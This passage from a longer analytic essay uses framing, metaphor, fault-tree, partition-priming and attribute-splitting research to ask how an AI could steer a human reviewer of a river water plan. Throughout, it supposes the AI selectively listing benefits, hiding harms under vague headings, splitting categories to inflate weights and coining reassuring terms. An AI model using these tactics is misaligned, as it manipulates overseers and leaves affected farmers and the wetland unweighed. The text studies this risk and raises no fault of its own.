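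### Before the term "sexual harassment"

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Miranda Fricker illustrates hermeneutical injustice with the case of Wendy Sanford as well as that of Carmita Wood. Sanford, an American woman, became depressed after her son was born in the 1960s, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. A friend persuaded her to come to a women's meeting where people were talking about postpartum depression. In about forty-five minutes, she came to see her misery as the result of physical changes and isolation rather than a personal failing.

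Sanford already knew she was miserable and presumably had words such as "isolated" and "tired". She grasped the new explanation in under an hour, so she seems to have been able to form it all along, but it had never occurred to her. This is a fairly clear case of a thought that was unlikely to come to mind. Such a thought can matter a great deal, since the explanation she did have made everything her own fault.

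Wood's case is harder to classify. Fricker argues that neither Wood nor the professor properly understood what he was doing to her, but that only Wood suffered from this lack of understanding, since the professor had no need to understand. Details in the journalist Susan Brownmiller's memoir *In Our Time* (1999), from which Fricker takes both stories, complicate this picture. None of the women in the group at Cornell had told anyone about her own experience until Wood told them hers. Before they settled on "sexual harassment", they considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", and decided that none was quite right. They could hardly have rejected these names without a fair idea of what they were trying to name. But they had been comparing experiences by then, so we can't infer much from this about what Wood could have put into words on her own a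 year earlier.

Other women did put it into words, at first without success. Paulette Barnes, who worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency, went to court claiming that her supervisor had abolished her job because she refused to have sex with him. She stated exactly what happened and why it was wrong, but in 1974, before the Cornell group had chosen its term, a federal judge in Washington dismissed her claim and put the dispute down to "an inharmonious personal relationship". In 1977, an appeals court accepted that such treatment could be sex discrimination.

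Several philosophers have criticised Fricker along these lines. José Medina, in *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013), argues that the members of a society do not all share one stock of concepts. A group may understand its own experience well while outsiders do not, and people can often convey an experience before it has a settled name if their listeners make an effort. Kristie Dotson, in *A Cautionary Tale* (2012), uses the term "contributory injustice" for what happens when listeners wilfully keep using inadequate concepts although better ones are available. Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), describes a similar refusal by people in dominant positions to learn the concepts that marginalised groups have developed. On all three accounts, much of what seems unthinkable to a group is something its members understand but cannot get across, and the audience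 is at fault.

The critics' account fits Barnes very well, and it may fit Wood. In an earlier paper, *Tracking Epistemic Violence* (2011), Dotson describes speakers who limit their testimony to what they expect the audience to understand. The record doesn't show whether Wood called her reason for quitting "personal" because she couldn't describe what had happened or because she could guess how the official would take it. Sanford's case still supports Fricker, since no hostile listener kept Sanford from thinking that she was isolated.

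### What a teacher of concepts could bring about

A teacher can hardly make a thought unthinkable for an adult who already has the words for it, since lessons only add to the words she has. At most, the AI could leave an existing gap unfilled. If the river reviewer has no concept for a technical way the forecasts could fail, she may never form the thought without help.

A teacher alone with one learner can't make a consideration unsayable, because that requires power over how other people react. But the districts could supply that power if their board adopted the AI's terms for its papers and meetings. A delegate who then asked which farmers went short in an "adequate" season might sound as if they hadn't read the documents.

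Making a consideration unlikely to come to mind takes much less than making it unsayable or unthinkable. The reviewer's time is limited, and the AI only has to keep her busy with good questions about supply and cost. She may then overlook what those questions leave out, as people do when a checklist lacks a category. Cohn's lapses suggest that this can happen to a well-prepared learner, although this evidence comes from one person in an unusual setting. The effect should be easy to undo, since one question from an outsider could bring the consideration back to mind.

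People have often closed such gaps by coining words. In a 1941 broadcast, Winston Churchill described German massacres in the Soviet Union as "a crime without a name", so the crime was thinkable before anyone had named it. Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer, published the word "genocide" in 1944, and the United Nations adopted a convention against genocide four years later. The women at Cornell chose the term "sexual harassment" in 1975, but the US Supreme Court did not recognise sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination until 1986.

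Lemkin had fled the German invasion of Poland and collected the occupiers' decrees, and the women at Cornell had experience from their own jobs. They all knew the cases before they looked for a name. The river reviewer, however, knows the plan mainly through the AI's account of it. The farmers in the district that goes short of water are best placed to name what is wrong with an "adequate" season.

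## How the description of the same facts changes judgements

For more than forty years, psychologists have studied how rewording a description affects people's judgements. They describe the same situation to two groups in different words and compare the answers. The participants already understand the words, so the results show how much a description can affect judgements before anyone is taught a new concept.

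The term "framing" covers two kinds of rewording. In equivalence framing, each description logically implies the other, as with "85 percent of patients are alive five years after treatment" and "15 percent of patients have died within five years of treatment." In emphasis framing, the descriptions emphasize different true aspects of the same thing. One newspaper might report the river plan as a cheaper supply of water and another as the end of a wetland, and readers couldn't infer either report from the other. Teaching a vocabulary is more like emphasis framing, but equivalence framing makes for cleaner experiments because a difference in the answers can't come from a difference in the stated facts.

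### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives the best-known example. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72 percent chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. About 78 percent of this group chose the second. The programmes are the same in both versions, and each saves 200 people on average.

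Critics object that the description of the certain programme is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers everyone. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people therefore read it as "at least 200". If so, both groups chose sensibly, because saving at least 200 people is better than the gamble, and letting at least 400 die is worse. Anton Kühberger reported in 1995 that the effect disappeared when he added the missing information. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, doubt Mandel's explanation because similar effects occur with gambles for money, where people are unlikely to read a stated sum as a minimum.

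*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested the objection that incomplete descriptions cause the effect. In four problems, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, 1,697 American adults chose between a certain option and a gamble with the same average outcome. With the standard wording, they took the gamble 23.8 percent of the time when the text described gains and 47.5 percent when it described losses. With complete descriptions of both options, the figures were 25.0 and 34.9 percent. Incomplete description therefore seems to explain more than half of the usual effect, but not all. The earlier studies that found no effect with complete descriptions typically had fewer than a hundred participants, so they could easily have missed one of this size.

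DeKay suggests that the remaining effect comes from small differences in how strong the phrases sound. "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". The milder phrases always describe the certain option, so they weaken its bad side in the gain version and its good side in the loss version. A model built on this assumption left no significant framing effect unexplained, although DeKay had not registered the model in advance.

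Some of DeKay's participants read about only one half of each option, and their choices varied far more.

| What the description mentioned | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Good half of the certain option, bad half of the gamble | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Both halves of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Bad half of the certain option, good half of the gamble | 62.0% | 82.3% |

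In the 600-person problem, the top row would pair "200 people will be saved" with "a two-thirds chance that no people will be saved". Both statements are true, and anyone who knows that 600 people are at risk can fill in the rest. Yet choosing which halves to mention changed the figures by 51 points with gain wording and 62 with loss wording, while switching between gains and losses changed them by at most 20. An AI that listed the certain benefits of its own plan beside the worst outcomes of a rival plan would be using the stronger of these methods, and wouldn't have to say anything false.

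### How large the effects are

Researchers who combine many experiments usually express the result as *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.5, the average member of the higher-scoring group scores above about 69 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

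*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to test whether people judge an act differently depending on whether the text mentions its good outcomes, such as lives saved, or its bad ones, such as lives lost. In experiments where each person read only one version, the effect size (*d*) was 0.50. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and correcting for this reduced *d* to 0.22. Such corrections are rough, but the lower figure is probably the better estimate.

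In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. It isn't obvious which finding applies to the river reviewer. Signing an approval is a behaviour, but it takes little effort and follows directly from her opinion of the plan.

Political metaphors have smaller effects on average. Across 91 experiments with 34,783 participants, metaphorical texts were slightly more persuasive than literal ones (*d* = 0.11). In 55 of these experiments, researchers changed only some of the words, for instance by writing of "casualties" in the euro crisis, and the effect was close to zero (*d* = 0.04). In the other 36, a metaphor organised the whole account, and the effect was larger (*d* = 0.22). For example, a report might treat an election as a military campaign, with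 opponents and strategies, whether or not it used warlike words.

This suggests that the concept behind a text matters more than its wording, as one would expect if vocabularies shape judgement. But these were different experiments with different aims, and an article about campaign strategy also reports different facts from one about policy, so some of the gap may come from the facts.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

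A long argument over metaphors for crime began with *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), in which Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. People wanted to organise a hunting party for the beast, but for the virus they wanted to find the source, develop a vaccine and teach residents better hygiene. Other participants then read a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Those who read that crime was a beast proposed more enforcement, such as extra policing, and less social reform than those who read that it was a virus. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that it works by changing how people understand what they read next, such as a sentence about the city's weakened "defense systems". Their 2013 paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence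 Reasoning*, reported a similar result when readers chose from a list of measures.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce the effect in one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and versions without the later phrases that might support the metaphor. The metaphor made no reliable difference in any of the four experiments. They calculated that the first three were too small to detect a small effect, so they ran the fourth. In the two experiments that asked for opinions both before and after the text, people moved towards enforcement whichever word they read.

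Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), focusing on how one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach, was classified. Both teams had counted it as enforcement because earlier raters had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In 2014, new raters placed it at 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined a new experiment with the relevant part of Steen's fourth. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, readers of the virus version seemed keener on enforcement than readers of the beast version, the opposite of what the theory predicts. When they counted it as reform, 34.0 percent of beast readers and 29.6 percent of virus readers chose enforcement, a difference in the predicted direction.

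The direction of the result depended on which concept the researchers applied to neighbourhood watches. The new classification is defensible, because separate raters made it and Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already noted in 2013 that this option was less clear-cut than the others. But a finding that reverses when one answer changes category needs a test without that answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran one, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and school reform. Of those who read the beast metaphor, 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who read the virus metaphor, a difference that was only just statistically significant. By party, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols. The metaphor probably influences some readers, but the effect is small and easy to miss.

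### What people know about the influence

Very few participants in the 2013 experiments thought the metaphor had played an important part in their decision. Two years later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky analysed the answers of 1,123 readers. About 65 percent could recall the word "beast" or "virus" or something close to it, and those who had forgotten it seemed just as influenced as those who remembered. But the effect was so small that the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

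People probably can't report the word's influence on them accurately, because someone who has read only that crime is a beast doesn't know what she would have chosen after reading that it was a virus. Researchers can detect the effect only by comparing groups, and even then they can't tell which individuals the word affected.

People who see both descriptions of the same facts can compare them. McKenzie and colleagues found little evidence beyond anecdotes for Kahneman's 2002 claim that people who are susceptible to framing wish their minds could avoid it. They asked participants to rate the same ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. When the researchers then put the descriptions side by side and pointed out that only the wording differed, just 15 percent of participants changed a rating. Those who had originally rated the beef differently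 thought, on average, that doing so was slightly reasonable, and arguments on both sides hardly changed their view.

People also disagreed about the disease problem. In two experiments that Deborah Frisch published in 1993, 69 percent and 47 percent of the people who had shown the framing effect said afterwards that the two versions deserved the same answer. So even if a warning about framing convinces the river reviewer that the wording influenced her, she may see no reason to change her verdict.

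### Opposing descriptions and discussion

Most framing experiments give each person one description and no chance to discuss it. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), the political scientist James Druckman used problems of the same type as the disease problem, but had some participants also read the opposite version and others discuss the problem in small groups before answering. The framing effect largely disappeared among people who had read both versions and in groups whose members had read different ones. Discussion reduced the effect less reliably when everyone in the group had read the same version.

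Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied competition between emphasis frames. One topic was a proposal to manage urban growth, which supporters could present as protecting open space and opponents as an economic burden. When people met strong arguments from both sides, the arguments tended to cancel out, and people's opinions stayed closer to their own values. Repeating a weak argument did little to help it against a strong one. An argument counted as strong if other people had found it persuasive, which doesn't guarantee that it was a good one. Amsalem and Zoizner also found only small effects in experiments with competing frames.

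These results are encouraging for public debate, where opponents have good reason to supply the other description. The river reviewer can restate a flattering figure in less flattering terms herself, but she can't bring up the wetland unless somebody has told her about it. Adding reviewers may not help if the AI has taught them all, because they would then resemble Druckman's groups in which everybody had read the same version. They could talk at length without anyone mentioning the wetland.

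### Are framing effects irrational?

Many decision researchers treat it as a basic rule of rationality that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. They call this rule "description invariance". McKenzie and colleagues argue that the rule depends on two assumptions that are often false: that the wording carries no information of its own, and that a rational person always has a definite preference.

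Sher and McKenzie tested the first assumption in 2006 with two plastic cups, one full of water and the other empty. They asked participants to pour half the water into the empty cup and then put "a half-empty cup" on the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants tended to choose the one that had been full. A listener can therefore infer from "half empty" that the cup was probably fuller before. In another experiment, people describing a research team's record were more likely to mention its successes if the team was strong. Somebody who hears that a team succeeded in 30 of 50 projects, rather than that it failed in 20, can reasonably guess that the speaker thinks well of it.

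Leong and colleagues (2017) showed that guesses about what is typical can produce a framing effect by themselves. People valued a basketball player more highly when they read that he "made 40% of shots" than when they read that he "missed 60%". Those who read the first version also gave lower guesses of how often typical players score. The researchers then gave these guesses, as background information, to a new group, who showed much the same effect even though they saw both figures for the player. The wording had much less effect on people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player achieves. Their knowledge of basketball did not reduce the effect in a medical example.

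This account works well for descriptions of a single quality, such as a survival rate. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established it for the disease problem, where both programmes get the same kind of wording. The account also assumes that speakers choose their words in the usual way. A doctor who says "85 percent survive" may be sincerely hinting that this is better than normal. An AI might use the phrase because it has picked up the same habit from human writing, or because the phrase wins approval. The reviewer would draw the same conclusion either way, and if the kind of plan is unfamiliar, she cannot check that conclusion because she does not know what is normal.

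The second assumption fails when a person's values are imprecise. Suppose the reviewer thinks a point of fairness is worth between two and three points of supply, and the current plan scores 5 on both. She should reject an alternative that scores 4 on fairness and 6 on supply, because one point of supply can't make up for the lost point of fairness. But if the alternative scores 7.5 on supply, the gain of 2.5 falls inside her range, and her values don't determine which plan she should choose. If she then prefers the current plan under one description and the alternative under another, neither choice is a mistake by her own standards.

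Such choices can still combine badly. In a 1984 experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people who took a sure gain in one problem and a gamble on losses in the next ended up with slightly worse combined prospects than if they had made the opposite choice in both. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that this happens much outside the laboratory, but it could matter to a reviewer who approves dozens of plans, each described in wording that favours it.

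The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that a rational person sometimes needs several frames at once. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student who had to choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. The student could describe staying as loyalty to her or as failing his country, and both descriptions would be fair. On Bermúdez's view, he should think the choice through under each description and compare the considerations each one brings out, even if the conflict remains. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Bermúdez applies this idea to self-control, fairness and cooperation, but doesn't use it to explain the disease problem. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, defends framing effects more broadly, arguing that they reveal adaptive ways of thinking rather than simple irrationality.

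These arguments persuasively defend the person who chooses, but they offer the reviewer little protection. When her values leave a decision open, whoever describes the options may be able to settle it for her, even if she reasons well. Bermúdez's advice would help only if she has a second frame to think with.

### From a sentence to a vocabulary

Participants in the crime experiments read one paragraph, and the versions that Thibodeau and Boroditsky compared differed by a single word. They say that they didn't design the texts to produce the largest possible effect, and that people ordinarily extend and repeat their metaphors. A reviewer who spends six weeks learning to ask whether a season was "adequate" will meet the term hundreds of times. She will also learn it before she sees most of the evidence, and the crime metaphor worked only when it came first. She can't translate the term back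 by subtraction, as she could turn the number of lives saved into the number of deaths.

Weeks of study could also weaken the effect. The basketball fans relied less on wording because they knew the game, and a reviewer who gets to know the river may come to rely less on the AI's descriptions. She would also have more time to hear from the farmers. The experiments don't show whether repetition strengthens a frame or makes people tire of it, so nobody can work out the effect of a whole vocabulary by multiplying the effect of a single sentence. Better evidence would come from people who spent weeks learning a new vocabulary and then made real decisions, as some American judges did after taking courses in economics.

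## How dividing and omitting categories changes weight

The framing experiments changed how a text described an option. A planner can also influence the reviewer by choosing the headings under which a plan's effects appear, even if every description is neutral. Suppose the AI's account of the river plan has headings for supply, running cost, forecasts and "other effects". The reviewer still has the words to ask about the wetland or the farmers. But since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to give less weight to things without their own heading and more weight to things that appear under several.

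### A car that won't start

Engineers draw fault trees, diagrams that list the ways a system could fail and group them into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed college students and car mechanics a tree for a car that fails to start. Its seven branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants did the same with a tree that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

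People with the full tree put nearly 40 of the 100 cases on those three branches. People with the shorter tree should therefore have added nearly 40 cases to "all other problems", but they added far fewer.

| Participants | "All other problems", full tree | "All other problems", shorter tree | Figure consistent with the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 14 | 47 |
| Mechanics | 6 | 22 | 44 |

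Mechanics know that ignition systems fail, yet their estimate was only about half the consistent figure. Since the estimates had to add up to 100, they assigned the other cases to the remaining branches, which made the battery and the fuel system look like bigger problems. The comparison shows that the estimates depended on the tree, but not which tree gave the more accurate picture of breakdowns.

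A branch of the tree also seemed more important when Fischhoff and colleagues presented it as two branches. Adding detail without changing the branches had only small effects, so the number of branches seems to matter more than the amount of detail under them.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people neglect "all other problems". People may think of fewer causes without headings to remind them. They may assign a missing cause to a remaining branch, such as counting a dead starter motor as battery trouble. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, which would be sensible if an honest expert drew it. Russo and Kolzow identified the lack of reminders as the general cause and concluded that ambiguous branches added to the neglect.

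People also forget considerations when nobody gives them a list. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people facing important decisions to write down their objectives, then to mark every objective that mattered to them on a master list. In three studies, the participants' own lists had left out nearly half of the objectives they marked, and they rated the omitted objectives almost as important as the ones they had written down. A case study at a technology firm gave similar results.

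Listing an objective can make it look important, so some participants may have adopted objectives when they saw them listed rather than remembered them. Either way, the river reviewer can't rely on her memory to supply the seven considerations that the AI's headings omit, and anyone who gives her a longer list will influence which ones she recovers.

### Breaking an event into parts

In *Fault Trees*, splitting a branch made it seem more important. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains such results by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In one experiment, students estimated a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 percent.

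The theory begins with the support s(A) for a description A, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. When she compares A with an alternative B, her judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Psychologists call breaking A into separate parts A₁ and A₂ "unpacking" it. The parts together have at least as much support as the whole, so s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂). Unpacking A therefore tends to raise A's judged probability, and unpacking B tends to lower A's judged probability.

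Suppose the reviewer assigns support of 2 to "the plan fails" and 8 to "the plan works", so she estimates a 20 percent chance of failure. If a critic replaces "fails" with three separate ways of failing, with a total support of 3.5, her estimate rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30 percent. If the AI instead divides "works" into several ways of succeeding, with a total support of 12, her estimate falls to 2/14, or about 14 percent. Neither the critic nor the AI has told her anything false, and they may not have told her anything new.

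The formula also implies that her probabilities for "fails" and "works" must add up to 100 percent, because both have the same denominator. Experiments have supported this prediction less well. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments that found totals both above and below 100 percent, and cite earlier work that found totals below it. The formula is therefore only approximate, but these results don't cast doubt on the unpacking effect.

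### Starting from equal shares

A person who knows nothing about ten candidates might give each a one-in-ten chance of winning. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, call such an equal share an "ignorance prior" and argue that it depends on how a question divides the possibilities. Two questions about the same event can therefore suggest different priors. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two outcomes, yes and no, and so a prior of one half. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven outcomes and a prior of one seventh.

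In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four of the original studies with 603 American adults. Half answered questions whose wording suggested two outcomes, and the rest answered questions that suggested the whole range of outcomes.

| Event | Average estimate, two outcomes suggested | Average estimate, whole range suggested | Equal share of the whole range |
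|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 31.9% | 26.7% | 14% |
| Michigan wins a scoring title among seven lacrosse teams | 27.7% | 25.1% | 14% |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 19.8% | 18.0% | 3% |
| The warmest day next week is a weekday | 56.8% | 66.9% | 71% |
| A particular applicant gets one of ten job offers for 100 applicants | 59.9% | 47.5% | 10% |

Every difference is in the predicted direction. The weekday question is especially useful because its equal share is above one half, and the second wording raised the estimates instead of lowering them. In the job question, participants had read part of a recommendation letter, so having some relevant knowledge didn't cancel the effect. But most effects were smaller than in 2003. The lacrosse result was statistically significant on only one of two tests, and the IBM result on neither.

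The original study also offered people a choice between a certain sum and a gamble that paid more if General Motors' shares rose most among the 30 companies. In 2003, 23 percent took the gamble when the wording suggested two outcomes and 11 percent when it suggested thirty. Ding and Feldman replaced General Motors with IBM and offered 10 dollars for certain or 50 dollars if its shares rose most. This time 21 and 24 percent took the gamble, which is not a reliable difference. This failure to replicate matters for the reviewer, who has to approve or reject a plan rather than estimate a probability. However, the new participants' choice was hypothetical, whereas some participants in 2003 received what they chose. The IBM estimates also differed more (21.9 against 13.9 percent) among people who answered that question first, so a series of similar questions may have weakened the effect.

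Some evidence suggests that grouping affects choices as well as estimates. Ding and Feldman cite a study by Feng and colleagues in which people chose among job applicants grouped by gender, nationality or university. People chose applicants who varied more in whichever attribute defined the groups, and so did experienced human-resources staff. Attempts to replicate another such experiment, in which people picked sweets from several bowls, have had mixed results.

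Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggested that people start from an equal split over whatever categories they see and then adjust too little. They found a weaker effect among people who knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible. Clemen and Ulu, in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe a judged probability as a mixture of the support for an event and a belief that all the categories are equally likely. A simple version is

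p = (1 − a)b + a/n,

where b is what the person would say without any pull towards equal shares, n is the number of categories and a is the strength of the pull.

If the reviewer would otherwise put the chance of a severe drought at 10 percent and a is 0.4, a list with two kinds of season, "severe drought" and "any other season", moves her estimate to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 26 percent. A list with five kinds (very wet, wet, normal, dry and severe drought) moves it to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 14 percent. The AI can therefore make severe droughts seem less likely by dividing the other seasons into more kinds.

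### Splitting the benefits of the river plan

Categories affect judgements of importance as well as probability. Suppose the reviewer scores the river plan from 0 to 1 in two categories, giving it 0.8 for benefits and 0.2 for protection from harm. She approves any plan with a weighted average of at least 0.6. With equal weights, the plan gets (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, so she rejects it.

The AI now divides benefits into supply, running cost and forecast accuracy, and she gives the plan 0.8 on each. With equal weights on these three categories and harms, the total is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65, and she approves. Her opinion of the plan's benefits and harms hasn't changed, but benefits now carry three-quarters of the weight instead of half.

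A critic could do the reverse. The river plan has ten considerations, three in its favour and seven against. If each of the seven also scored 0.2, equal weights would give (3 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.2)/10 = 0.38. But "local skill" and "control" could easily have shared a heading, so weighting the rows equally doesn't give a neutral verdict either.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described with three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives with more attributes. The bias appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's overall judgements of the options.

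Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments on this "splitting bias", including the one just described, and the bias appeared in all five. It has appeared even among people told to avoid it. However, most participants in this research were students making hypothetical decisions, and in one experiment some of them treated the task as an arithmetic exercise.

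Few people give every objective equal weight. Marttunen and colleagues also analysed 61 real decisions about energy and the environment. Where they could compare the weights on two to four main objectives, the lowest averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only about 5 percent of the sets of weights were close to equal. Group averages can hide this. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) shows that they tend towards even weights and don't describe what individuals do.

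The formula for a partial pull also works for weights, and it shows how much the AI could gain by splitting a category. The river plan passes only if benefits carry at least two-thirds of the weight. Suppose the reviewer would otherwise weight benefits and protection equally, and a is 0.4 as before. Three benefit headings then give benefits a weight of 0.56, so she still rejects the plan, and the AI would need eleven to change her verdict. If a is below one-third, no number of benefit headings is enough. Splitting could therefore settle a close decision more easily than a lopsided one.

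However, a form that gives every box the same weight has a pull of exactly 1, whatever the person filling it in thinks. Long lists can have a similar effect even when the weights are unequal. In three of the real decisions, each with 17 to 27 detailed objectives, the five to eight least important objectives together weighed as much as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues note that the participants may have wanted this.

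### When detail deserves more weight

A more detailed category may deserve more weight. The reviewer may have undervalued the vague category "benefits" until the AI pointed out that a steadier supply would keep a hospital open and save an orchard. The students who judged causes of death separately may likewise have remembered illnesses that "natural causes" hadn't brought to mind.

This defence works when the new headings reveal separate effects that the reviewer had left out of her original weight. She should then give benefits more weight even after they are back under one heading, since she now knows what that heading contains. The defence fails when the headings count the same effect several times. "Average supply", "litres per household" and "days with full reservoirs" all largely measure how much water the plan delivers, so good scores on all three shouldn't count three times.

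The AI also has to treat benefits and harms alike. If it describes the hospital and the orchard but leaves the wetland, the farmers and the droughts under "harm", the reviewer learns more about the benefits but doesn't learn how detailed a description of the harms would have been. Her new weight may be worse than the old one even if it is a reasonable response to what she has learned.

Researchers can sometimes check which list leads to better probability estimates, for example by comparing the estimates with records of deaths. But Marttunen and colleagues point out that when two methods produce different weights, nobody can know which set better reflects what the person values. The experiments on splitting therefore show that people are inconsistent, but not which answer they should have given.

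### Weighting in a hierarchy

Decision analysts often ask people to weight the main objectives first and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. If the reviewer gives half the weight to benefits and half to protection, the benefits of supply, cost and forecasts share the first half. If each benefit scores 0.8 and protection scores 0.2, the plan scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, however many benefits the AI names.

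This arithmetic works only if seeing the list of parts doesn't change the weights people give the main objectives, and some experiments suggest that it does. Some analysts therefore hide the parts until people have set those weights. But the reviewer must then decide how much "protection from harm" matters before she knows what harm the plan could do. Marttunen and colleagues recommend starting with the parts, because people then understand better how much is at stake under each main objective.

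A hierarchy can also create the opposite bias. If the reviewer gives protection half the weight, its seven considerations get about 0.07 each on average, while the three benefits get about 0.17 each. If she thinks all ten matter equally, protection should get 0.7. Marttunen and colleagues call this the "asymmetry bias" and found signs of it in practice. In 71 percent of 103 sets of weights from 23 of the decisions, objectives in the smallest branch had more weight on average than those in the largest.

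Weights also tend to spread further apart when people use a hierarchy. In *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987) found this when they had 37 non-experts judge what mattered in a choice between nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. The same pattern appeared in the other comparisons that Marttunen and colleagues reviewed.

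Analysts can also show the reviewer the best and worst outcomes under each heading, so that she weights the difference between them instead of the heading itself. Marttunen and colleagues describe a wind-farm case in which one person gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a ten-point scale, seven times the weight of a 117-million-euro difference in cost. That person may have meant this, or may have been comparing "acceptance" with "cost" in general. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a statistical model that estimates how far people's weights have shifted towards equality and corrects for it.

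Whoever designs the hierarchy also chooses its main headings. If the AI makes supply, cost, forecasts and protection from harm the four main headings, weighting them equally produces 0.65 again. The districts could choose the main headings themselves before the AI explains its plan, but they would have to work largely from memory, and the people in Bond, Carlson and Keeney's studies left out nearly half of what mattered to them.

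## Concepts with a judgement built in, and the power to define them

Suppose the AI adds one more term, "recoverable shortfall", to its account of the river plan, and defines it as any shortage that later deliveries make up in full within twelve months. The definition is precise and leaves open whether such shortages are acceptable. But people are usually glad to hear that a loss is recoverable. A reviewer who reads that the plan causes only recoverable shortfalls may feel reassured before she asks what happens to a farm that gets its July water in October.

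### Thick concepts

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage "thick". Whether they apply depends on the facts, since a traitor must have betrayed someone, but applying one also usually gives people a reason to act. "Good" and "right" are thin by comparison, because calling a plan good reveals very little about what it involves. Planners often use thick words such as "efficient", "wasteful" and "resilient", which describe a scheme and also praise or criticise it.

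Michael Dummett, in *Frege: Philosophy of Language* (1973), showed how accepting a word can commit a speaker to an inference. His example was "Boche", a slur for Germans from the world wars. Speakers applied it to anyone of German nationality, and concluded from it that the person was barbarous and unusually cruel. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, calls the rules for applying a word its entry rules and the rules for what follows its exit rules. Someone who accepts both rules for the slur can argue like this:

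1. Karl is German.
2. Anyone who is German is a Boche (entry rule).
3. Anyone who is a Boche is cruel (exit rule).
4. Therefore Karl is cruel.

The slur appears in neither the first line nor the last. A speaker who adopts it has accepted the step from "German" to "cruel", perhaps without considering it. Denying that Karl is a Boche doesn't avoid the conclusion, because by the entry rule he is one, so the speaker has to reject the word itself.

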